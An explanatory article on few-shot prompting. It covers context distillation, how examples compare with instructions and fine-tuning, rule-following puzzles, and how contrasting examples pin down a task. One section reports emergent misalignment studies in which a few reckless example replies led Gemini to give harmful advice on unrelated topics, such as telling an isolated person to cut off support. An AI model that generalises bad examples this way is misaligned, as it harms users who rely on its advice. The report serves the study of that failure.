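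### Moving the prompt into the weights

Context distillation removes the prompt altogether. To make a model behave without the prompt as the original does with it, Askell and colleagues minimised the loss

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is a text that follows it, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, which doesn't get the prompt. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the next token t, it is

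D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. The original model with the prompt gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the model in training gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. It falls to zero when the model in training also gives 0.8 and 0.2.

For the texts, the team used equal parts of ordinary pretraining data and material from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They labelled the Stack Exchange answers as an assistant's replies. They then put the fourteen conversations before each text and ran the 52-billion-weight model on the result. For every position in the text, they stored the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities.

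Next, they removed the conversations and trained models of all sizes to reproduce those probabilities from the text alone. They grouped all the tokens outside the top 50 into a single 51st option. The texts didn't have to show good behaviour, because the models learned from the prompted model's predictions rather than from the texts themselves.

The distilled models performed almost as well as the prompted ones. Contractors preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time (50% would be a tie), which the researchers took as weak evidence that distillation had lost something. Both methods reduced toxic text by similar amounts in the larger models. Distillation also beat ordinary fine-tuning on the fourteen conversations, but this advantage shrank considerably when the team added a short prompt after training.

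Distillation now also serves as a baseline for newer ways of writing a prompt's effect into a model's weights. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tests it on a Qwen model with half a billion weights, where the distilled model agreed with the prompted one 82.9% of the time. There is less practical reason to distil a prompt than in 2021, at least where caching is cheap. A distilled prompt still takes up no room in the context window and adds no delay, but it would save only $1.57 per thousand calls in the Fable 5.2 example.

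### The same examples as training data

Anyone with a set of examples can also fine-tune a model on them. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* compares the two uses. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Examples | In the prompt | Fine-tuning with Adam | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| 16 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
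| 32 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.8 |

Adam is a standard training algorithm, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. Prompting did much better than fine-tuning with four examples. It had almost stopped improving by 16 examples, and fine-tuning had overtaken it by 32.

On other tasks, fine-tuning needed far more examples to match prompting. Bertsch and colleagues found that prompting generally beat LoRA when examples were scarce, and that on most datasets LoRA never matched the longest prompts. Fine-tuning all the weights usually gave the best results, but it took many more examples than the context window could hold. On the task with 151 categories, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Mosbach and colleagues in which fine-tuning an older family of models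 on only 16 examples generally beat prompting.

Cost can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues note that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be a better choice than prompting with 1,000, because the fine-tuned model needs less computing for each reply. But running a separate model for each task can cost more than running one general model with different prompts.

Methods with similar accuracy can generalise differently. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each with one of two made-up labels, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels. The researchers used the same examples in the same order for prompting and fine-tuning, then tested the model on all 10,000 possible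 pairs.

Prompting and fine-tuning learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy, although the fine-tuned model was more confident. The prompted model relied more on rules it had presumably picked up in pretraining. It tended to draw the line close to the diagonal, as if labelling each pair by which number was larger. It also gave new pairs the label of an earlier pair that shared one of their numbers. Some of this bias remained after 200 examples of each label. The fine-tuned model also did better when the line happened to suit such rules, but it was less biased towards the diagonal.

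The order of the labels could override the task. When the two labels strictly alternated in the prompt, the model gave every new pair the next label in the pattern, whatever the numbers were, even if the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label. Less obvious patterns, such as one that repeated every eight examples, had little or no effect.

The fine-tuned model's activations for different pairs collapsed into two groups, one for each label. The prompted model kept much more information about the individual pairs. Confavreux and colleagues think this could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises less well from few examples, since fine-tuning suppresses details that don't matter for the training task but might matter for a new one.

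## Examples compared with instructions

An instruction states a rule, and an example is one case of someone following it. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* includes a sample prompt that uses both. The instructions tell the model to label product reviews with one word, "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral". This rule covers every review but doesn't settle what counts as neutral. One example helps by showing the label "Neutral" for a review that calls a product's battery life okay and its ear pads cheap. The examples alone would leave other things open, such as whether the model may use a fourth label.

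Instructions became a practical way to steer models only after developers began training models to follow them. A base model treats an instruction as text to continue, as GPT-3 did when it answered a request about the moon landing with more requests. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) excluded base models from its tests because their replies were often repetitive or ignored the instructions. Wei and colleagues trained an early model, Finetuned Language Net (FLAN), on tasks written as instructions. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 in over 80% of evaluations when neither model was given examples. GPT-3 probably gained so much from examples in 2020 partly because it couldn't reliably learn the task from a description.

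### When the examples break the rule

A model that can follow instructions may still follow the examples when the two conflict. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how often this happens. In one test, a user tells the model to answer "USA" to every question. In the scripted turns that follow, the assistant answers "EU" each time. The user then asks a new question, and the model writes its own reply.

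The number of scripted turns ranged from 1 to 50, in twelve steps, and the researchers ran 35 sets of questions at each step. They gave 13 models five instructions to repeat a fixed phrase and eight that required a full reply, such as translating each question into Russian while the scripted turns translated it into French. Three more instructions, which they tried on three of the models, brought the total to 16. These are the percentages of replies that followed the instruction, averaged over all numbers of turns:

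| Model | Fixed phrase | Full reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |
| Average of all 13 | 27 | 43 |

Half of the twelve steps had eight scripted turns or fewer, so a model that always obeyed up to eight turns and never afterwards would score 50%. In four of the models, a single contrary turn reduced obedience on fixed phrases to half or less. Llama 3.3 still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 turns, and Camassa and Shiller don't know why.

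General capability didn't explain these differences well. On fixed phrases, the scores didn't correlate significantly with results on either a test of graduate-level science or a test of following precise instructions. On full replies, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.55, but neither was statistically significant. With only 13 models, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

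The three extra instructions tested why models resisted better when writing full replies. One asked for a one-word classification of each question, which requires reading the question but produces repetitive answers. The other two asked for a few sentences about a random animal or a random geography topic, whatever the question was. GPT-5.2 followed the classification instruction 17% of the time and the other two 79% and 94%. Gemma-3 27B showed a similar but smaller difference. This suggests that varied replies help models follow the instruction, perhaps because the model's copying mechanisms have less to copy. However, Llama 3.3 followed instructions most often when the answers were short and fixed.

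For some models, compliance also depended on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when the phrase was true or in favour of being helpful, and 6% of the time when it was false or against being helpful. Most other models showed a much smaller gap. In full replies, several followed the instruction more often when it told them to express a dislike of being helpful.

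Reasoning before the reply raised GPT-5.2's score on full replies from 57% to 92%, and Hermes-4's score on fixed phrases from 2% to 68%. But it didn't always work. In one case, Hermes-4 reasoned that it should answer "USA" and then answered "EU".

On the inference account, the scripted turns are evidence about the assistant in the conversation. An assistant that has ignored its instruction ten times will probably ignore it again. Training to follow instructions has to overcome that prediction, and it apparently works much better in some models than in others.

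A developer can create a milder version of this conflict by accident. For example, a prompt might ask for one-sentence answers while its examples, written for an earlier version, run to three sentences. The model may well write three. The percentages above don't show how likely this is, because every scripted turn in the experiment openly broke the rule, but they suggest that prompts for one-word labels need the most careful checking. A developer should therefore compare each example with each instruction whenever either changes, particularly because even one inconsistent example among correct ones can do harm.

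The same problem can arise during a long conversation, where the model's own replies accumulate as examples. If the model breaks a rule early and nobody corrects it, later replies may repeat the mistake.

Asking a model what it will do is an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. In the fixed-phrase tests, models predicted in 14% of cases that they would follow the instruction, but followed it in 27%. Llama 3.3 also predicted this in 14% of cases, but followed the instruction in 93%.

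### One sentence against a definition

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%.

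The researchers then placed another sentence between the instruction and the text to complete, without saying that the two were related. The effect depended on how the sentence fitted the instruction:

| Instruction | Sentence placed after it | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed, as if the instruction had been the opposite one |
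| "Letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed, back to "mouse" |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | "Mouse" less likely, "letter" little changed |

With no instruction before it, the sentence about a letter eating crumbs raised the probability of the ordinary answer, "mouse", by 5 points and barely changed that of "letter". The sentence had little effect on its own, but it could change how the model responded to an instruction.

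In both reversals, the model came to favour the word it had just read. The last row of the table is evidence against simple repetition as the explanation, because "mouse" became less likely after a sentence that contained it. Goworek and Dubossarsky don't claim to know the mechanism. They tested one model without letting it reason. Their instruction was about how to interpret a word, but the test measured which word the model produced.

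The third row matters most for people who write prompts, because its sentence is ordinary. Suppose a company's prompt defines "active customer" as someone who has bought something in the past month. An example that uses the phrase in its everyday sense might weaken that definition, even though nobody would notice anything odd about it.

### Whether worked reasoning still helps

Either examples or instructions can get a model to reason. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that examples with written-out reasoning steps improved models' answers to mathematical problems. Kojima and colleagues then found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce such reasoning without examples.

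Cheng and colleagues tested whether the examples still add anything. They ran instruction-tuned models, mostly from 2024, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems). Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, so they were comparing that instruction alone with the same instruction plus examples.

On GSM8K, the models usually did as well or better without examples once the researchers fixed a scoring error. The scoring program had taken the last number in each reply as the answer, often missing the boxed one, which made the examples seem to help. Several methods of choosing the examples made little difference. Replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" also had little effect, which suggests that the models made little use of the reasoning in them.

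Solutions from the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better as examples than the usual ones, but they seldom beat the instruction alone. Older or very small models, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, did benefit from examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned the reasoning patterns in the examples during training.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that examples could even do harm. They tested three models on GSM8K with 1 to 16 examples, either from the dataset or from the model's own correct solutions. The columns for examples give the best result from any number of them:

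| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Dataset examples | Model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, lost almost 10 points when given the dataset's examples. It lost nothing with its own solutions as examples, so the likely cause was imitating an unfamiliar style. Llama gained 13 points from the dataset's examples, but the short instruction helped it slightly more.

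Qwen's results show especially clearly that the additional examples taught the model how to format its answer without improving its reasoning. When a program looked for the answer in the dataset's own notation, the model scored 3.0% with one example and 81.1% with sixteen. When the researchers instead asked the model to restate its final answer, it scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen.

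All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on newer reasoning models is less direct. *Absurd World* (2026) used puzzles in which the rules of the real world had changed. Reasoning models solved all of them without examples, so examples couldn't have improved their scores. The paper reports that few-shot prompts consistently lowered performance, but doesn't give a definite explanation.

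Worked examples still matter for base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions generally raised base models' scores on a set of competition problems. The developers left examples out for harder problems because examples could limit how long a model reasoned. Two other base models then did substantially worse.

Examples can also help outside mathematics. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples improved most results in text classification, and the gains were largest for small models and subjective tasks. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, gained about 10 points on a sarcasm recognition test. The line between sarcasm and plain rudeness is partly a convention of the test, and examples can show a convention that is hard to state.

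The 2025 finding therefore probably holds for current reasoning models on mathematics, where they need no help working out the steps. It doesn't extend to tasks where the examples show what kind of answer the writer wants.

### What the developers advise

AI companies' advice has moved in the same direction. In 2024, Anthropic recommended three to five examples and said that more would improve performance, while Google recommended always including some. In later guidance for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that examples aren't always necessary and that newer models are very sensitive to the details of examples.

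Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. It advises making them close to the real use, varied enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns, and enclosed in tags to separate them from the instructions. For models that reason before replying, Anthropic suggests giving a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer.

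OpenAI is more inclined to start without examples. Its *Reasoning best practices*, written for the o-series reasoning models, recommends adding a few only if the output has more complex requirements. It warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results, as one would expect from Camassa and Shiller's experiment.

For a later model, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing examples and instructions one group at a time, rerunning the same tests after each removal, and keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. OpenAI reports that leaner prompts raised scores in some internal coding tests by roughly 10 to 15%. Those prompts may also have had fewer repeated instructions and simpler tool descriptions, so the figure doesn't show the effect of removing examples alone.

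OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has no advice on few-shot examples and relies on written instructions for most purposes. An exception is visual design, for which OpenAI suggests a reference image because it can contain details that are hard to put into words.

Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends using examples to control the format, phrasing and scope of replies, and always pairing them with clear instructions.

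Anthropic also advises developers to explain the reason for an instruction. For instance, a developer who forbids ellipses can add that software will read the reply aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. The model can then avoid other text the software couldn't pronounce, a requirement that wouldn't be clear from the bare rule or a few examples.

Training offers a parallel. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models in several ways and tested their behaviour in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from the situations tested. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories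 of AIs behaving well. The results show that cases closely matched to a test can teach a model little beyond it, but not that examples fail in general, since the stories are examples too.

### Teaching or a record

People choose examples differently when they mean to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, work first presented in 2016, describe a teacher who wants a learner to infer an idea h and has to pick some data d:

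P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The teacher favours data that would make the learner confident of h, and α sets how strongly. For example, h might be "even numbers". Someone drawing even numbers at random is as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a learner who sees the first set may think the idea is "the number 2". If the learner would give "even numbers" a probability of 0.1 after the first set and 0.9 after the second, a teacher with α at 1 picks the second set nine times as often as the first. With α at 2, the teacher picks it 81 times as often.

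In one experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others also had to show a partner which goal was the right one. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how many times out of three each person took a route that ruled out the alternatives. The average was 1.82 for people who were showing a partner and 1.05 for the rest.

In another experiment, people crossed a grid and lost points for stepping on tiles of some colours. Those who were demonstrating made detours over the safe colours and even went back and forth between them. This was inefficient, but it made clear which tiles were safe.

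A reader can likewise take examples as a record or as lessons. Someone who takes them as a record should expect new cases to follow the same proportions, while someone who takes them as lessons should ignore the proportions. GPT-3's bias towards the most common label fits the first reading, as does the inference account, in which nobody has selected the examples to make a point.

The evidence from instruction-tuned models is mixed. In one of Camassa and Shiller's tests, Hermes-4 was told to translate into Russian but was shown 43 scripted turns in French. It reasoned that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction and that the examples showed what the user wanted. But in the case where it answered "EU", it had described the earlier replies as the assistant's mistakes.

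Camassa and Shiller also told six models that the earlier replies were scripted and that the scripting would stop. Five of them followed the instruction more often, with Gemma-3 12B's compliance rising from 14% to 54%. But Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, and the average gain of 8 points wasn't statistically significant. The added text also repeated the instruction, which could account for some of the improvement. A cleaner test would use the same examples twice, describing them once as a teacher's choices and once as entries from a log.

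Writers can benefit from choosing examples as a teacher would, even if the model treats them as a record of someone doing the task. Ho and colleagues gave a standard learning algorithm paths across tiles from people who were simply doing a task and from people who were trying to show what the tiles were worth. The algorithm assumes that everyone is simply doing the task, but it still estimated the tiles' value more accurately from the second group's paths.

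## When examples fail to pick out a behaviour

Suppose a few-shot prompt contains three questions with answers. They are about the capital of Peru ("Lima"), the author of *Middlemarch* ("George Eliot") and what George Eliot ate for breakfast on 4 May 1871 ("I don't know"). The writer wants the model to say "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know the answer. But the examples also fit a rule of saying it for trivial details, for questions that contain a date, or for every third question. The general argument that examples can't convey certain behaviours starts from this ambiguity.

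### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An example contains only an input and an output, without the reason for the output.
2. The model adopts whichever rule best explains the examples, given its training.
3. For some behaviours, the right output depends on something the examples omit.
4. The examples therefore fit both the wanted behaviour and an imitation of how it looks, and the model may adopt the imitation.

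Examples leave out different information for different behaviours. An example of honesty about uncertainty doesn't show what the prompted model knows. "I don't know" is honest from a model that lacks the answer and false from one that has it, but the example is the same for both. An example of a refusal doesn't show where the boundary lies between similar requests that should be refused and those that should be answered. An example of a concise reply doesn't show what the author considered and left out.

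Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a model may go wrong. To conclude that examples can't convey a behaviour, one would also have to show that no further examples could distinguish the behaviour from its imitation, or that the model would produce the imitation whatever examples it was given.

### Wittgenstein, Goodman and positive examples

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learnt to write out a series by adding 2. The pupil gets every number right up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that this continues the series in the same way. The numbers up to 1000 also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

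The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains Saul Kripke's later version. Someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for small numbers and 5 for all others. Every sum the person has done fits both meanings. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" creates the same problem for predictions. An object is grue if it is green before some future time and blue afterwards, so every green emerald found so far supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".

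Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule a person was following. The writer of a prompt has an easier problem, because they know which rule they want and only have to convey it. Kripke denies that the simplicity of addition answers the sceptic, but simplicity does help with prompts. A learner that prefers simple rules will usually guess right when the wanted rule is simple, but it will guess wrong if an unintended rule that fits the same examples is simpler, as "say so if the question contains a date" may be.

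Learning only from correct cases adds another difficulty. A child who thinks "dog" means any four-legged animal will find that every dog people point out fits this idea. To correct the child, someone has to say that a cat isn't a dog. Most few-shot prompts likewise show only replies the writer approves of, so no example contradicts a rule that is too broad.

### How a narrow rule gains support

One reply to this last difficulty is Bayesian. If all the examples fit a narrow rule, that would be a coincidence under a broader rule, so it is evidence for the narrow one. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that picks whole numbers up to 100 by a hidden rule and produces 2, 16 and 4. The numbers are all even, but they are also all powers of 2.

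The range contains 50 even numbers and 7 powers of 2, counting 1. If the program picks at random from a set of size |h|, the probability of any particular n numbers from that set is

p(examples | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

Each number that fits both rules therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of 2" by 50/7, or about 7.1. Suppose a learner starts out thinking "even numbers" a hundred times as likely:

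| Numbers seen | Odds for "powers of 2" over "even numbers" | Probability of "powers of 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 7 to 100 | 7% |
| 2 | 51 to 100 | 34% |
| 3 | 364 to 100 | 78% |
| 4 | 2,603 to 100 | 96% |

The learner comes to reject the broad rule without seeing a single counterexample.

What a writer leaves out of the examples can also be evidence. Suppose a shop wants its assistant never to mention competitors, and without that rule the assistant would mention one in 20% of its replies. Three example replies that mention no competitors are about twice as likely with the rule as without it, since 1/0.8³ is 1.95. Twenty are about 87 times as likely. Examples can therefore show that a behaviour is unwanted, provided that there are enough of them and that the behaviour would otherwise have appeared fairly often.

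But the reply has two limits. It favours the narrower rule even when the writer meant the broader one. If someone meant "even numbers" but happened to choose 2, 16 and 4, the learner would become confident that the rule was "powers of two". The reply also assumes that the rule produced the examples. In a few-shot prompt, the writer picks the inputs. If the writer used only questions about geography because those came to mind, the same arithmetic would support the rule "answer only questions about geography".

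Padmanabhan and colleagues showed five language models lists of numbers or cities and asked whether the program that produced each list would also produce some other item. They found no strong evidence that the models narrowed their guess at the rule as the lists grew. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" to 85% of the questions about numbers, compared with 24% for people. When the prompt stated the properties of each item, such as being even or a power of 2, most of the models began to prefer the narrower rule, and GPT-4o's answers about numbers closely matched people's.

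OpenAI's o1-mini generalised too little from a single example. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave it 255 sets of one to four numbers. Given one number, people guessed that nearby numbers or other multiples might belong too, but o1-mini accepted little beyond the number itself. Given four, its answers matched a Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did. The formula that best described its answers picks whichever rule makes the examples most probable, ignoring how plausible the rule was beforehand, so from a single example it picks "this number and no other".

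### Which of two rules a model follows

When two rules fit the examples equally well, the one a model follows shows its existing bias. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured these biases in GPT-3. In one case, the examples labelled "1" were positive film reviews and those labelled "0" were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. The team then tested the model on reviews for which the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. GPT-3 followed sentiment 92% of the time and topic 8%.

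In this case the model's behaviour was easy to change. Adding the instruction "Classify based on the topic" raised the share of answers that followed topic to 99%, and so did replacing the labels "1" and "0" with "movie" and "food".

Si and colleagues ran similar tests on sentiment, toxicity, question answering and whether one sentence implies another. They used 16 examples per prompt and corrected for the model's bias towards particular labels. On the last two tasks, the base model often relied on superficial features, such as whether two sentences used the same words, while the instruction-tuned version usually relied on meaning. On toxicity, neither model clearly relied on one more than the other.

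They also tried four ways of steering the models towards the alternative rule instead of the task's usual one. For the contrasting examples, they replaced half of the 16 with cases where the two rules disagree and gave them the label that the alternative rule requires. These are the average changes, in percentage points, in how often the model followed the alternative rule:

| Change to the prompt | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
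|---|---|---|
| Label words that name the feature | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| An instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| An explanation after each example | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Contrasting examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The result for contrasting examples counts against the idea that a model adopts the rule that best explains the examples. In these prompts, the usual rule matched only half of the labels, while the alternative matched all of them. A model that followed the evidence should have used the alternative nearly every time. The instruction-tuned model did so about 52% of the time, up from 30.5%. None of the four methods consistently overcame a strong preference.

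GPT-3 is an old model, and later models may be easier to steer with examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can help models that take both images and text overcome what they learned in training. The study used up to 32 examples, some of them counterfactual.

### Whether models adopt a rule at all

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models received 100 or 200 labelled cases that only one rule of the permitted kind could explain. Each case listed seven or eight attributes as low, medium or high, and the rule depended on at most four of them.

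The models labelled new cases correctly 67 to 83% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. When the researchers asked for the rule, the models got it completely right in at most 6% of cases. They usually listed nearly every attribute as relevant. Applying their stated rules to new cases gave only 50 to 63% accuracy, so the models weren't using those rules to make their predictions.

These models made many mistakes even though the examples were unambiguous. A failed few-shot prompt is weak evidence that its examples were ambiguous, because the model may have used them poorly.

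Models can also find a rule that fits every example but isn't the one the writer intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 handled a puzzle in which a grey template shows how to complete a coloured shape. Part of o3's rule was to delete the most frequent colour. This removed the template in every example, but only because grey happened to be the most frequent colour each time.

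Models also don't always choose the simplest explanation. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, facts about fictional kinds of creature and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. For example, if several breeds of cat are all cute, one rule for all cats is a simpler explanation than a separate rule for each breed. The models did well on the easiest problems, but on harder ones their hypotheses often explained every observation without being the simplest set.

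### Bad advice that spreads

Examples can also change a model's behaviour well beyond what they show. In emergent misalignment, a model picks up one narrow bad habit and then behaves badly on unrelated matters. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, and Afonin and colleagues later produced it with examples in a prompt. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated what triggers it.

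In one experiment, researchers put eight reckless replies about money or extreme sports in a prompt for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it 64 other questions. They presented the replies either as earlier responses, followed by a space for the next one, or as excerpts from documents. Gemini gave badly misaligned answers to fewer than 1% of questions with the document excerpts. When the replies appeared as earlier responses, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for the financial replies and almost 32 points higher for the sports replies.

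The difference remained on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or breaking the law. For instance, Gemini told someone who felt isolated after moving abroad that they should cut off their existing social support.

The framing mattered more than the layout. Question-and-answer pairs had no effect when the prompt labelled them as negative examples or as other people's cases. A log of an assistant's replies about money produced misconduct in 3.9% of answers, and adding a request to continue in the same style raised the rate to 52.3%. With the documents, the same request raised the rate from 0% to 68%. Harmless documents caused no misconduct with or without the request, so the effect required both bad content and a reason to continue it.

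As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, some of this is ordinary instruction-following, since a model that follows a request to imitate harmful text will produce harmful text. But the prompts in the main comparison contained no such request.

The effect also depends on the model. It appeared in Grok 4.1 and, more weakly, in Kimi K2.5, but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them, and longer prompts led to more refusals.

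Eight reckless replies about money fit both "be reckless about money" and "be reckless". The arithmetic of the number game favours the narrower rule, but Gemini often acted on the broader one. This may be because its training text contains more speakers who are reckless in general than speakers who are reckless only about money, which would give the broader rule a higher prior.

These results partly support the general argument, because the examples failed to limit a behaviour to the topic they covered. But eight examples were enough to bring out a disposition across topics that none of them mentioned, so a model can adopt a behaviour that its examples don't fully show. Similarly, Anthropic's fourteen conversations made models favour harmless replies without demonstrating a refusal. The framing results also qualify the premise that an example carries only an input and an output, because the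 surrounding text can convey how the model should use it.

### Examples that separate two rules

If two rules fit all the examples, a prompt writer can add a case where they disagree. Suppose a company wants its assistant to pass complaints about charges to a person but answer other billing questions itself. A prompt might show "Why did you charge me twice?" with a reply that passes it on, next to "When will you charge me?" with a direct answer. The pair rules out "pass on anything that mentions a charge". Such pairs help most when the two inputs are nearly identical, because few differences could explain the different outputs.

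Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, measured how much this kind of choice matters. They built two sets of examples for the same hidden relation, one that fitted several plausible rules and one that pointed more clearly to the right one. The test questions were the same for both. In a task where the answer was the name of a sport, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights gave these percentages of correct answers:

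| Examples in the prompt | Ambiguous examples | Identifying examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| 8 | 20.2 | 60.2 |

Adding ambiguous examples didn't help. In a second task, where the answer was a person's name, the model did fairly well even with ambiguous examples. It scored 65% with eight of them and 85% with eight identifying ones.

Adding more examples doesn't help identify the task if every example fits all the possible tasks. Tong and colleagues showed this in a simpler experiment where the possible tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication. The example "0 and 0 give 0" fits all three, so a thousand copies of it would leave their relative odds unchanged. An example for which the three operations give different answers multiplies the odds for the right one by about 220, even with a 5% chance that the example's answer is wrong.

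Small transformers trained to identify the operation had an average error of 6% when given 8 examples that all distinguished the operations. With 32 examples, of which about a quarter did so, the error was 13%, although both prompts contained about 8 useful examples on average. The number of useful examples varied by chance in the longer prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

Another option is to show a wrong output and label it as wrong, but this worked poorly in at least one test. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo one correct solution and one incorrect solution to similar problems and told it to learn from the first and avoid the mistakes in the second. It did worse on all seven sets of reasoning problems than when it was given two correct solutions chosen at random. On grade-school mathematics, it scored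 71.7%, compared with 77.7% for the two correct solutions.

The wrong solution does not fully explain the poor result, because two correct solutions to similar problems also did no better than randomly chosen ones on any of the seven sets. On three sets, they scored the same as the mixed pair. Liang and colleagues had more success using the model's mistakes to choose correct examples. They looked for a problem that the model had got wrong and that resembled the new one, then showed the model the solution to a similar problem it had got right. One version or another of this method gave the best score on every set.

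A wrong answer may be more useful as an example for guiding a model's conduct than for guiding its reasoning, because it can show a reply that the writer considered and rejected. Liang and colleagues didn't test that use, but the results from Gemini at least suggest that clearly labelling a bad reply can stop a model from imitating it.

Contrasting examples only help if the writer has noticed the ambiguity. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robotics study, describes a person who shows a robot how to move near a laptop. If the distance from the laptop varies, the robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't paying attention to it. The study's robot estimates which features the person probably neglected, then asks for a demonstration that deals with them. A writer could do something similar by testing a prompt on cases where the likely rules give different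 answers and adding an example wherever the model goes wrong.

Models can also supply some missing information. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models followed building instructions that left out details. When the speaker could be expected to leave out only what was clear from context, the models filled the gaps as intended in 89 to 98% of cases, without any examples. The study tested gaps in instructions rather than in examples, but the results show that a model may still be able to infer information missing from the text.

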